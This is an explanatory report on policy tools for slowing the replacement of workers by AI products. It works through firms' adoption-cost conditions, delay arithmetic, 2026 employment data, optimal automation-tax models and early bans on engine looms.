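# Policy instruments for slowing the replacement of workers by AI products

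## How a firm decides to replace a worker, and where policy can act

Governments can influence how quickly firms move work from employees to machines. They can tax the machines, change the taxes on employing people, license products or occupations, require notice before layoffs, or restrict where automated systems may operate. Most of these instruments are older than AI, and governments have often used them for purposes unrelated to technology. All of them affect the pace of automation through the firm's calculation of whether a machine or a person can do a given task more cheaply.

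The calculation concerns tasks because a job is usually a bundle of them. A customer-service agent looks up accounts, answers routine questions, calms angry callers and writes notes, and software may be able to do only some of that work. A labor-substituting AI product is one that a firm uses to do tasks it would otherwise pay a person to do. This definition depends on how the product is used, so the same chatbot replaces labor when it settles a billing query without an agent and assists labor when it drafts a reply that the agent corrects and sends. That makes it hard for a statute to define what it covers.

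Pacing means changing how fast firms adopt a technology, without necessarily changing how far adoption eventually goes. For example, one tax might delay a firm's switch from 2027 to 2029, while another that looks similar might prevent the switch altogether and so reduce the extent of adoption. Whether slower adoption is worthwhile depends largely on what workers and governments do with the extra time.

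### Replacement, assistance and new work

Economists separate several effects of a new technology on employment. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, define the replacement effect as a fall in the labor a firm needs for a given quantity of output. They contrast it with the reinstatement effect, the creation of new jobs tied to the technology itself, such as the programming and data management jobs that came with office computers. Under the real income effect, cheaper production lowers prices or raises incomes, so people buy more and firms may hire to meet the demand.

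Their review covered 127 studies of industrialized economies, published between 1988 and 2021, and found more support for the job-creating effects than for replacement. This is only partly reassuring, because counting studies gives large and small effects equal weight, the evidence predates the spread of generative AI, and low-skill, production and manufacturing workers lost out even in these studies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement intensified over the past four decades while the creation of new work did not always keep pace.

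A firm can replace a task without dismissing anyone. As Hötte and colleagues note, it may find other useful work for the people who did the task. It may also let numbers fall as people leave, or not open a position it would otherwise have opened. When a firm never creates a job, there is no worker to notify or compensate, and the loss falls on a job seeker who probably doesn't know about it. Forgoing a new job is also the cheapest option for the firm, which owes no severance and has nobody to retrain. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than people will therefore probably reduce hiring before it causes layoffs.

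### The adoption condition

The firm's side of the matter fits in one line. Giving a task to a machine saves money when

c(1 + t) + m < W

Here c is the AI product's price for the task, and t is an ad valorem tax, set as a percentage of that price. W is the full cost of having a worker do the task, including payroll tax. The term m is the cost of integration and supervision, which covers connecting the system to the firm's records, redesigning the workflow, checking the output and repairing mistakes, with one-off spending spread over all the tasks the system will do. Suppose a worker costs $20 per insurance claim, and integration and supervision cost $8. The firm then gains from switching if the AI product costs less than $12 per claim, including tax.

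Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work with a fuller version. Each firm in their model can have a task done by AI at cost c or by a person at wage w, and each further task is harder to integrate than the one before. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures the difficulty. The firm stops when that cost has eaten up the saving, w − c. With very many competing firms the automated share comes to (w − c)/k, or to everything if that figure exceeds one. (With few firms each holds back somewhat, because laid-off workers are also customers; their argument for a tax starts there.)

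In this formula, an ad valorem tax slows automation but does not change its eventual extent. A tax at rate t changes the share to (w − c(1 + t))/k. As AI gets cheaper, the tax shrinks with the price, and the share approaches w/k, as it would without a tax. A fixed charge of x on every automated task does not shrink, so the share approaches (w − x)/k instead. The fixed charge therefore leaves some tasks with people permanently, unless integration is so easy that firms automate everything in either case.

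Each of the five instruments acts on a different part of the condition.

| Instrument | What the government does | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Makes it dearer to have a machine do a task, by taxing equipment, AI use or each task moved | t, or a fixed sum x beside c |
| Change in employment taxes | Cuts payroll tax or subsidizes wages | W |
| Licensing | Requires approval of a product, or a licensed person to do or sign off the work | m |
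| Notice requirement | Makes a firm wait between announcing layoffs and carrying them out | A waiting period after the condition holds |
| Deployment rule | Limits where, when or with what human staffing an automated system may operate | A prohibition, whatever the costs |

These categories overlap. A product license works as a prohibition until the regulator grants it, and a deployment rule that allows a machine to run only with a person watching adds to m. Existing taxes also favor replacement. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), points out that a US firm pays social security contributions for every worker and none for AI. Taxes therefore already account for some of the gap between W and c, and a government could narrow it without adding any preference for human labor.

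### How much delay a policy buys

If machine costs are falling, a policy that tightens the adoption condition may only postpone the day when it holds. The delay bought is the length of that postponement. Let c fall at a constant rate g, so that after T years it stands at its starting value times e^(−gT). Without a tax, the firm switches when c has come down to W − m. With an ad valorem tax it has to wait until c reaches (W − m)/(1 + t), and at rate g the extra fall takes

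delay bought = ln(1 + t)/g years.

W and m have dropped out. The same percentage buys the same delay on a two-dollar task and a two-hundred-dollar one. A per-task tax of x behaves differently, because the firm now waits until c reaches W − m − x:

delay bought = ln((W − m)/(W − m − x))/g years.

This grows without limit as x approaches W − m. Once x equals W − m, even a free machine would save the firm nothing, so the firm never adopts it.

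If c halves every year, then g = ln 2, or about 0.69, and a 10% ad valorem tax delays replacement by ln(1.1)/ln 2 = 0.14 years, about 50 days. A 100% tax delays it by one year. For the insurance claim, where W − m is $12, a charge of $3 per claim delays replacement by five months, $6 by a year, $11 by about three years and seven months, and $12 permanently.

A payroll tax cut that lowers the worker's cost by $3, a $3 charge on the machine, and a rule that adds $3 in supervision costs all shift the threshold by the same amount. The charge raises government revenue, the tax cut reduces it, and the supervision rule puts the cost on the firm without raising revenue. A 60-day notice requirement delays replacement by at most 60 days, and not at all if the firm anticipates reaching the threshold and gives notice early. A prohibition delays replacement only for the part of its term that falls after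 the date on which the firm would have switched.

The yearly halving is a simplifying assumption, not an estimate. If c took two years to halve, the 10% tax would delay replacement by 100 days. The cost of a task can also rise for a while, for instance when a firm moves to a larger model or lets the system take more steps on each case.

A more serious limit is that a tax must be very large to protect tasks that are already far past the threshold. If an AI product handles the claim for $1, an ad valorem tax would have to exceed 1,100% before the worker became the cheaper choice again. When the product's price halves every year, a 10% tax has no effect on any task that passed the threshold more than 50 days before the tax began. A tax that a legislature debates for a year will therefore come too late for many of the tasks it was meant to cover.

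Organizational change is often a bigger obstacle than the price of AI. Where m exceeds W, no price of AI is low enough for the firm to replace the worker, so a tax on c has no effect. Where c is already small, the date of adoption depends on how fast m falls. If c stays at $1 per claim while m falls by $2 a year, a 10% tax adds ten cents and delays adoption by about 18 days. Rajan's Chicago Booth Review article describes firms in roughly this position. He thinks the main obstacle is fitting AI into existing workflows, followed by uncertainty about what it will cost, and he reports that many large companies are still running pilots and putting off decisions on hiring and firing. He expects competition to force them to act eventually.

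### AI adoption and jobs in late 2026

To measure adoption, Rajan relies on the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% of employer businesses said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey period ending October 4, 2026. The figure was 25.0% for the period ending November 1, but by then the Bureau had changed the question. Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Averaged over the six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size class below 50.

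Other measures are much higher, mostly because they count something else. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compared three of them for the end of 2025, and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains why they differ. The Census figure of about 18% counts small and large firms equally. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's 78% weights firms by headcount, so one executive's "yes" counts for all of the firm's employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) makes clear that the data describe businesses in the transaction records of Ramp, a payments company.

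Use is also shallow in most firms. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026, in *AI and Employment*) summarized a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Sixty-four percent had changed nothing about the business to use it. Among firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, though, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks had risen from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

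For the previous six months, 95.7% reported no effect of AI on total employment, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the same supplement, bears on m. It found that firms that used AI in more of their functions and invested more in their operations to accommodate it were more likely to report job cuts. With both factors controlled for, employees' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to cuts. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that reorganizing the firm removes more jobs than buying the tool does.

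Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

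The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer people, not because more people left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to complement their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it predates generative AI, it shrinks once they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

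France shows a similar shift in hiring. In a 2026 post for the Banque de France, *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations after the end of 2022. Terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

The Census answers are fairly easy to reconcile with the payroll gap. A firm that has stopped recruiting juniors can truthfully report that AI did not change its headcount, and workers in their early twenties are a small part of most payrolls. The gap is harder to reconcile with *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which found no significant rise in US unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young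 people without degrees. Including those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result. Graduates shut out of exposed occupations may have found work elsewhere, in which case the damage would appear in the kind of job they hold and not in the unemployment rate. The payroll gap may also be due less to AI than its size suggests.

Managers expect AI to affect their firms more than it has so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. For the next three years, the executives predicted on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

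## When economic theory favors slowing automation

The adoption condition describes when a firm saves money by switching to a machine, but not whether society would gain if firms switched later. Many public-finance economists would say it would not. In their view, a government should let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then share out the proceeds through taxes and transfers. Economists who favor slowing automation accept much of this reasoning but dispute one of its assumptions. The size and duration of the tax they recommend depend on which assumption they reject.

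### The case against taxing machines

The standard view is that governments should not tax intermediate goods, such as robots and AI services, which firms buy to make other things. This view rests on the production efficiency theorem, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. The theorem applies even if a government has to raise its revenue through other taxes that distort people's choices, such as how much to work.

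Suppose a tax on machines leads firms to use a costlier production method than they need to. Without the tax, the economy could produce more with the same labor and materials. If the government can tax everything households buy and sell, each item at its own rate, it can remove the machine tax and keep the prices and wages households face unchanged, even if the prices firms face change. Households would then work and buy as before, and the government could distribute the additional output. This would make some people better off and no one worse off, so the machine tax cannot be part of the best policy.

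In the previous section's example, a worker costs $20 per insurance claim. If the AI product costs $7 and integration and supervision cost $8, the firm could handle the claim for $15. An automation tax of $6 per claim would keep the worker in the job, but it would raise no revenue and make each claim cost $5 more than necessary. Without the tax, the government could use part of that $5 to compensate the worker. If she can earn $16 for the same time elsewhere, she loses $4, which the saving covers. If her next-best job pays $10, she loses $10, so automation leaves her and the firm poorer combined. The theorem excludes this case by assuming competitive markets, in which a wage reflects what the worker could earn elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, argue that automation may disproportionately affect jobs that pay workers more than they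 could earn elsewhere.

In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) question another of the theorem's assumptions, that there are enough separate taxes to change every relative price in the economy. For labor, this would mean taxing a bookkeeper and a software engineer at different rates even when they earn the same income. Actual income taxes do not do this, because tax authorities observe what people earn, not what they could earn.

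This limitation alone does not justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency remains optimal if workers differ only in how much they get done, so that two slow workers can do the work of one fast one. A tax on machines then cannot change their relative wages. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this conclusion can fail when workers are not interchangeable. If machines replace one kind of worker and make another more productive, taxing machines raises the pay of the first relative to the second, which achieves some redistribution that an income tax alone cannot.

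Economists once held a similar view of capital in general. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) describes how work from the 1970s and 1980s suggested that governments should not tax capital income at all, and how later research found reasons of both fairness and efficiency to tax it.

### Workers who cannot change occupation

Guerreiro and colleagues build on Naito's result. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one of the two occupations before they start work and keep it until they retire. The government wants to support routine workers, but everyone faces the same tax schedule. This limits how generous the support can be, because a highly paid non-routine worker can earn a routine worker's income by working fewer hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes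 working less to collect the support less attractive and lets the government offer more of it.

In a model calibrated to the US economy, the optimal robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone who chose an occupation before robots became cheap has retired. People who have yet to choose can still respond to incentives, so the government does better to treat future routine workers less generously, which encourages more people to acquire non-routine skills.

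A government would find it hard to keep to a fixed end date for a robot tax. At every later date there will be workers who can no longer switch to other work, and the government would gain by taxing robots again to help them. If people expect this, fewer of them will train for work that robots cannot do. The tax may therefore need some protection against renewal, but the model does not address how a legislature could provide it.

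The argument does not depend on lost tax revenue, which was Bill Gates's reason for proposing a robot tax in 2017. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises both output and total tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for Europe. European countries tax capital more lightly than labor, so when automation shifts income toward capital, revenue grows more slowly than the economy. In the paper's benchmark for the European Union, output grows by 12%, but the government deficit widens by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services expand with demand. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points. Fiscal pressure may be a reason to change what governments tax or spend, but it is not in itself a reason to slow automation.

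Uwe Thuemmel reached a result similar to Guerreiro and colleagues' in a model that divides non-routine work into cognitive and manual occupations and lets wages vary within each occupation. According to *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026), his optimal robot tax is at most 1%.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived a formula for the optimal tax that requires few assumptions about how the economy works and relies instead on measured effects of robots on wages at different points of the wage distribution. If robots lower wages at the bottom relative to the top, taxing robots helps the lower-paid workers whom the government wants to help. Using the available estimates, they found that a small tax was optimal. They also set out conditions under which the optimal tax falls as automation advances. Unlike the tax of Guerreiro and colleagues, theirs has no planned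 end date, because it addresses permanent inequality rather than the losses of one generation.

The same logic could justify subsidizing AI. Bastani and Waldenström describe a study of customer support in which an AI tool raised the productivity of inexperienced and low-skilled workers but had almost no effect on experienced ones. Slowing a technology that narrows wage gaps in this way would work against the government's aim of reducing inequality. But this tool assisted workers, and an AI product that replaced them in the same call center could widen the gaps. The wage effects of industrial robots do not establish how either kind of AI would affect inequality.

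### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that a government should slow automation even if it does not care about inequality. Workers whose occupation is automated lose income at first and recover part of it as they find other work. They would like to borrow against their later income, but lenders will not lend them enough. A dollar today is therefore worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years.

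Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can borrow and save freely. The output gains from automation build up slowly as workers move to other occupations, while the losses to displaced workers come early. Firms therefore automate more than they would if they discounted the future as heavily as the workers they displace. A tax on automation shifts some income toward the early years. In the theoretical version of the model, the government can combine the tax with labor market programs so that displaced workers gain and nobody else loses.

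In their calibration to the United States, the optimal tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the time until half of the eventual automation has happened from 16 to 22 years. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is a modest 0.20%, and this estimate depends heavily on the calibration. In 2022, Beraja had put the gain from halving the pace of automation at 4% of consumption.

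The alternative is to give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker to help them as much as the tax does. They think such a program would cost far more than anything the United States now budgets for workers displaced by trade.

Whether the argument applies to AI depends on who loses work. Beraja and Zorzi note that robots, automated cashiers and autonomous vehicles tend to displace people with little savings, while AI that processes language tends to affect skilled workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily. However, the hiring gap described in the previous section affects people in their early twenties. Many of them have no savings and some have student debt, so they may fit the model better than the average office worker does.

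### How gradual a transition should be

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) addresses pacing most directly. In its model, initially identical workers hold different jobs, and a new technology arrives that can do some of these jobs. The technology's cost falls every year, and firms adopt it once that cost, including tax, is below the wage. This is the adoption condition with integration costs set to zero. Displaced workers move to other jobs at a steady rate. Everybody earns more in the long run, but workers in the disrupted jobs first earn less for years.

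Their optimal tax rate at any moment is a sum over groups of workers:

tax rate = Σ (B/M) × v × e

B is the group's total wages, M is total spending on the technology, v is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the group than to the average person, and e is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. Suppose that for disrupted workers, B is twice M, v is 0.25, and e is 0.15. Their term contributes 2 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 7.5%. If half of them find other jobs and nothing else changes, it contributes 3.75%, and once all of them have moved, the tax falls to zero.

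Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States. The wages of people who held these routine jobs in 1985 grew 16% less by 2007 than those of comparable workers. The model reproduces this gap when workers can leave disrupted jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year. The optimal tax is 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then declines, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the fastest phase-out. Without the tax, automation makes disrupted workers 1–3% worse off over their lives and other workers 8% better off. The tax turns the disrupted workers' loss into a slight gain and reduces everyone else's gain by one to two percentage points.

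If workers can save, the best policy is to block adoption completely for four to five years, which gives them time to build up savings and start looking for other work. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing a technology in advance and committing to deploy it later. A 60-day notice requirement applies the same principle but leaves workers little time to save or retrain.

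A small tax on using a technology discourages only the uses that barely saved money, so the economy loses little, and the government collects revenue on the rest. Slower technical progress, by contrast, raises the cost of every use and brings in no revenue. In the same calibration, halving the speed at which automation technology improved would have lowered welfare by 0.42%, even without any automation tax. By this reasoning, a rule that adds to the cost of every automated task, without raising revenue or providing some other benefit such as safety, is more like slower progress than a tax.

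Lehr and Restrepo also specify what would weaken their case. If the government could direct payments to the people who had lost out, there would be no reason to tax the technology. In practice, identifying them is costly. Under the US program for workers displaced by imports, payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of lost wages. A tax can also encourage workers to stay in jobs that will disappear, so the government should phase it out faster, and in some versions of the model it should subsidize the technology later. The formula also leaves out learning between firms. If firms learn how to use a technology from early adopters, adoption is too slow even without a tax, and the optimal tax has to be balanced against a subsidy.

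The tax rates cannot simply be applied to AI. In the calibration, automation's cost advantage grew by an average of about 1.4% a year between 1986 and 2007. At that rate, a 7% tax delays automation by about 4.7 years, consistent with the four to five years that Lehr and Restrepo report. If the price of an AI product halves every year, the same tax delays automation by 36 days, and a 4.7-year delay would require a tax of roughly 2,600%. The optimal delay might well differ too. Workers who lose a job within two years have less time to prepare than workers whose pay erodes over twenty, but a percentage tax is least able to provide the long delays that would help them.

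### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

So far the harm from automation has fallen on workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms also harm one another, because every worker they lay off was somebody's customer. In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. Workers spend a share λ of their pay on it, and a laid-off worker recovers a share η of the lost wage w through a new job or through transfers. Each automated task therefore lowers spending on the product by

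ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The loss spreads evenly over all N firms, so a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N but keeps the whole saving, s = w − c. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where k again measures the difficulty of integration. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, equal to the loss each firm imposes on its rivals, closes the gap.

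Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms and AI that costs 30% of the wage. Half of workers' pay goes to the product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their income. With the wage and the integration parameter k both set to one, this gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per automated task | 1 − 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Spending lost per automated task | 0.5 × (1 − 0.30) × 1 | 0.35 |
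| Part of the loss that the firm bears | 0.35/7 | 0.05 |
| Share of tasks that firms automate | 0.70 − 0.05 | 65% |
| Share that maximizes joint profit | 0.70 − 0.35 | 35% |
| Corrective tax per task | 0.35 × 6/7 | 0.30 |

The tax is 30% of the wage, which equals the price of the AI. The robot taxes of Guerreiro and colleagues start at 7% of the price of a robot. At 65% automation, firms still earn more than they would with no automation, but their profit gain is only about a quarter of what it would be at 35%. Workers' total income, including what they recover, is 45.5% lower than before automation, compared with 24.5% lower at the joint optimum.

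More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist bears the whole loss from its layoffs, so it voluntarily stops automating at 35%. Two firms automate 52.5%, and with very many firms the share approaches 70%. Firms cannot solve the problem by agreement either, because each firm's most profitable choice is the same whatever the others do. A firm that held back would lose the savings from automation and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs.

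The tax does not have to be exact. A charge of 0.15, half the correct amount, brings automation down to 50% and, if the government returns the revenue to firms, recovers three quarters of the lost profit. But 35% automation is the best outcome only for owners. A planner who gave workers' income a weight of one third and profits a weight of two thirds would allow no automation in this example. This extreme result should raise doubts about how the model measures welfare.

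#### Why profit taxes and basic income do not change the choice

If automating a task adds $1 to a firm's profit, it still adds 75 cents after a flat 25% tax on profits, so the firm automates it anyway. This holds only if the tax treats all costs alike. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo argue that the US tax code favors machines over labor.

A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount, whether or not they have lost a job. Firms sell more, but automating one more task still saves a firm 0.70 and costs it 0.05 in lost sales, so its decision doesn't change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher sales may attract new firms, and more competition would widen the gap. Wage insurance and severance pay, however, go only to people who have lost work, so they raise η and reduce the spending lost with each automated task. Basic income would still support people who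 lost their jobs, even though it wouldn't reduce firms' incentive to automate.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the product, but changing this assumption makes little difference. If owners spent half of their profits on it, firms in the example would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, and the joint optimum would still be 35%. The last tasks that firms automate save very little after integration costs, so they create almost no profit for owners to spend, while the laid-off worker loses a full wage. However, the model also leaves out spending by the people who build data centers, generate power and write software, who receive the money that firms pay for AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with several industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one reduce sales in all the others. This is plausible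 only if spending by owners and AI suppliers does not make up for those lost sales.

A more basic difficulty is that the welfare calculation counts the revenue firms lose when prices fall but not what buyers save. In the basic model, a machine produces exactly as much as the person it replaces, and firms sell everything they make at whatever price buyers will pay. When laid-off workers spend less, output stays the same and the price falls, so buyers as a group get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their welfare measure understates gains in real consumption when AI also raises output. They find that more productive AI makes the distortion larger, because each firm expects to gain customers from its rivals and these expected gains cancel out across firms.

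Counting goods instead of money gives a different reason for concern. If η reflects new jobs rather than transfers, a displaced worker in the example then produces goods worth 0.30 elsewhere. Replacing her uses AI worth 0.30, plus the cost of integration. Even the first automated task therefore adds nothing to total output, whether there is one firm or many. The problem is that most of her working time is wasted, as it was for the claims worker whose next-best job paid $10. On this reading, the size of the problem depends much more on re-employment than on the number of competitors.

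The model omits monetary policy. A single injection of money would act like a basic income and would not change firms' choices. But central banks respond to shortfalls in spending. If a central bank replaced every dollar of spending that layoffs removed, an additional layoff would no longer reduce other firms' sales, and firms would choose 70% automation, which would also be best for them jointly. No central bank can do this exactly, because it acts with a lag, has less room when interest rates are near zero, and steers spending in the whole economy rather than in the industry where the layoffs occur. Even so, total demand would fall lastingly only if monetary policy failed for years, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

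If displaced workers recover their entire wage, ℓ is zero, the distortion disappears and no corrective tax is needed. If they move to better-paid work, firms automate too little and the government should subsidize automation. In the example, the tax falls from 0.30 to about 0.09 if workers recover 80% of their wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect recovery to be incomplete, citing evidence from past layoffs that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. They also propose spending the tax revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later.

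If recovery does not improve, the tax lowers the final level of automation as well as slowing its pace, as any fixed charge per task does. If AI were free, firms in the example would eventually automate 95% of tasks without the tax and 65% with it. A country that imposed such a tax when other countries did not might also push the work abroad.

Falling profits during large layoffs would be a sign of the distortion, since cost-saving technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the necessary scale and describe their result as a vulnerability, not a diagnosis of the present economy. The Census headcount figures in the previous section support their assessment. Nobody has yet observed the distortion that a tax of 30% of the wage would be meant to correct.

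### Results from 2026 that point in other directions

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies the reasoning of the robot-tax models to cognitive and manual workers. It assumes that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual wages and that traditional machinery does the reverse. As long as the government has to stop cognitive workers from passing as manual workers to collect support, AI makes this easier, so the government should subsidize AI and tax traditional machinery. Once AI has lowered cognitive wages so far that manual workers could gain by passing as cognitive workers, AI makes the problem harder, and the government should tax AI and subsidize traditional machinery.

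Growiec and colleagues describe this as the point at which cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Workers in their model cannot change type, so the condition is about relative pay. A government that followed their advice would track how office workers' wages compare with those of electricians and care workers, and might well subsidize AI for some years before taxing it. They do not calculate a tax rate. Basic income does not change their conclusions because it affects neither the production technology nor the incentive to imitate the other group.

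Nakatani and Miyamoto compare four taxes in a model of the US economy with skilled workers, unskilled workers and owners of capital. Automation replaces unskilled workers, and the government gives them any additional revenue. After a 50% rise in the productivity of automation equipment and software, the optimal robot tax is zero, because the harm from lower investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. The optimal tax on capital income is 3.6%, but it raises welfare by only 0.01%. The optimal consumption tax is 66.8%, which raises welfare by 9.19% but lowers output by a fifth. They caution against reading that rate as a policy recommendation, since it results from changing one tax at a time.

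Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the optimal robot tax rises from zero to only 1% if productivity triples. The tax depends more on how easily machines can replace people. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly firms shift from labor to machines when their relative cost changes. The optimal tax is zero at their baseline elasticity of 1.9 and approaches 10% at an elasticity of 20. An AI system that could do nearly everything an employee does would belong toward the upper end of this range.

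Other recent models focus less on the pace of automation. Bastani and colleagues mention work by Kleven and Zidar in which automation justifies more progressive taxes on wages. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood model a government that uses its income to finance transfers. A later section covers their proposals for taxing AI.

### What decides between the models

The disagreement is smaller than the range of tax rates suggests, because the models cover different periods and differ in what else the government can do.

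| Model | Tax early in the transition | Tax in the long run | What would remove the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 7% | Zero | Workers can change occupation |
| Costinot and Werning | Small, positive | Small, positive | Machines do not widen wage gaps |
| Beraja and Zorzi | 5–7% | Zero | Displaced workers can borrow |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7.5–10% | Zero | Payments reach those who lose out |
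| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | 30% of the wage per task | The same until re-employment improves | Displaced workers recover their full income |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Not calculated | Zero | No case at the baseline |

Nakatani and Miyamoto find that the optimal robot tax is zero, but they compare only steady states, the situations before and after the economy has fully adjusted. Guerreiro and colleagues, Beraja and Zorzi, and Lehr and Restrepo also find a zero tax optimal once the economy has adjusted. Their taxes exist to help people through the transition, which Nakatani and Miyamoto leave out. In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, the government can also send money to unskilled workers as a group, which removes much of the reason for protecting these workers' wages. Their result is therefore good evidence against a permanent robot tax but weak evidence against a temporary one.

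If a government could quickly identify the people who lose work to AI and replace their income, most of these arguments for slowing automation would disappear. The record of US trade assistance suggests that this is difficult, and AI may make it harder. A worker whose factory closes because of imports can at least document the layoff, but a graduate whom no firm hired cannot show that AI was the reason.

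How fast displaced workers find comparable work matters as much. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia's removal of most of its trade protection between 1990 and 1992. They concluded that this pace would have been right if workers had been able to leave the affected industries at a rate of about 20% a year, but the actual rate was about 3%. No comparable estimate exists for occupations exposed to AI, and the evidence on young workers in the previous section is mixed. If graduates shut out of exposed occupations are finding equally good jobs elsewhere, reallocation is fast and there is little to gain from delay, but the case for delay is stronger if they are taking worse jobs.

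The models also differ on what such a pattern would imply. Guerreiro and colleagues would tax robots to protect older workers who can no longer retrain, but experienced workers in the US payroll data show no comparable loss so far. People still at school can choose another field, and in their model the government should let these students see the full effect of automation on wages. Recent graduates in exposed fields are in a worse position because they have already chosen and have forty years of work ahead of them. A delay of a few months would do little for these graduates, and one long enough to help them would also keep cheaper services from everyone else.

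## Earlier attempts to slow machines or charge for them

The models in the previous section assume that a government can impose a delay and that firms will comply. City councils, parliaments and unions have tried to slow the adoption of machines since at least the seventeenth century, and employers often found ways around the restrictions. Bans tended to move the machine to another town or country. Agreements that paid workers to accept new methods held up better, but some sped up mechanization, and the money went mostly to people who already had jobs.

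### Bans on looms, finishing machines and computers

A weaver on a traditional ribbon loom made one ribbon at a time. The engine loom, which spread from the Netherlands in the early seventeenth century, let one person weave a dozen or more at once. After protests by ribbon weavers, the Dutch States General restricted the loom in 1623 and again in 1639, then allowed it with conditions in 1661. Cologne prohibited it in 1676, and an imperial edict extended the ban to the Holy Roman Empire in 1685. Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719, which suggests that many manufacturers were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765.

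The eighty-year delay applied only where the emperor's edicts did, and the Swiss city of Basel lay outside his authority. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, weavers there rebuilt a Dutch version of the loom around 1670 and only then gained an advantage over their French competitors. Rural cottage weavers operated the machines. Weavers in towns that enforced the ban kept their old methods but had to compete with cheaper ribbons from places like Basel, so the bans probably hurt some of the weavers they were meant to protect.

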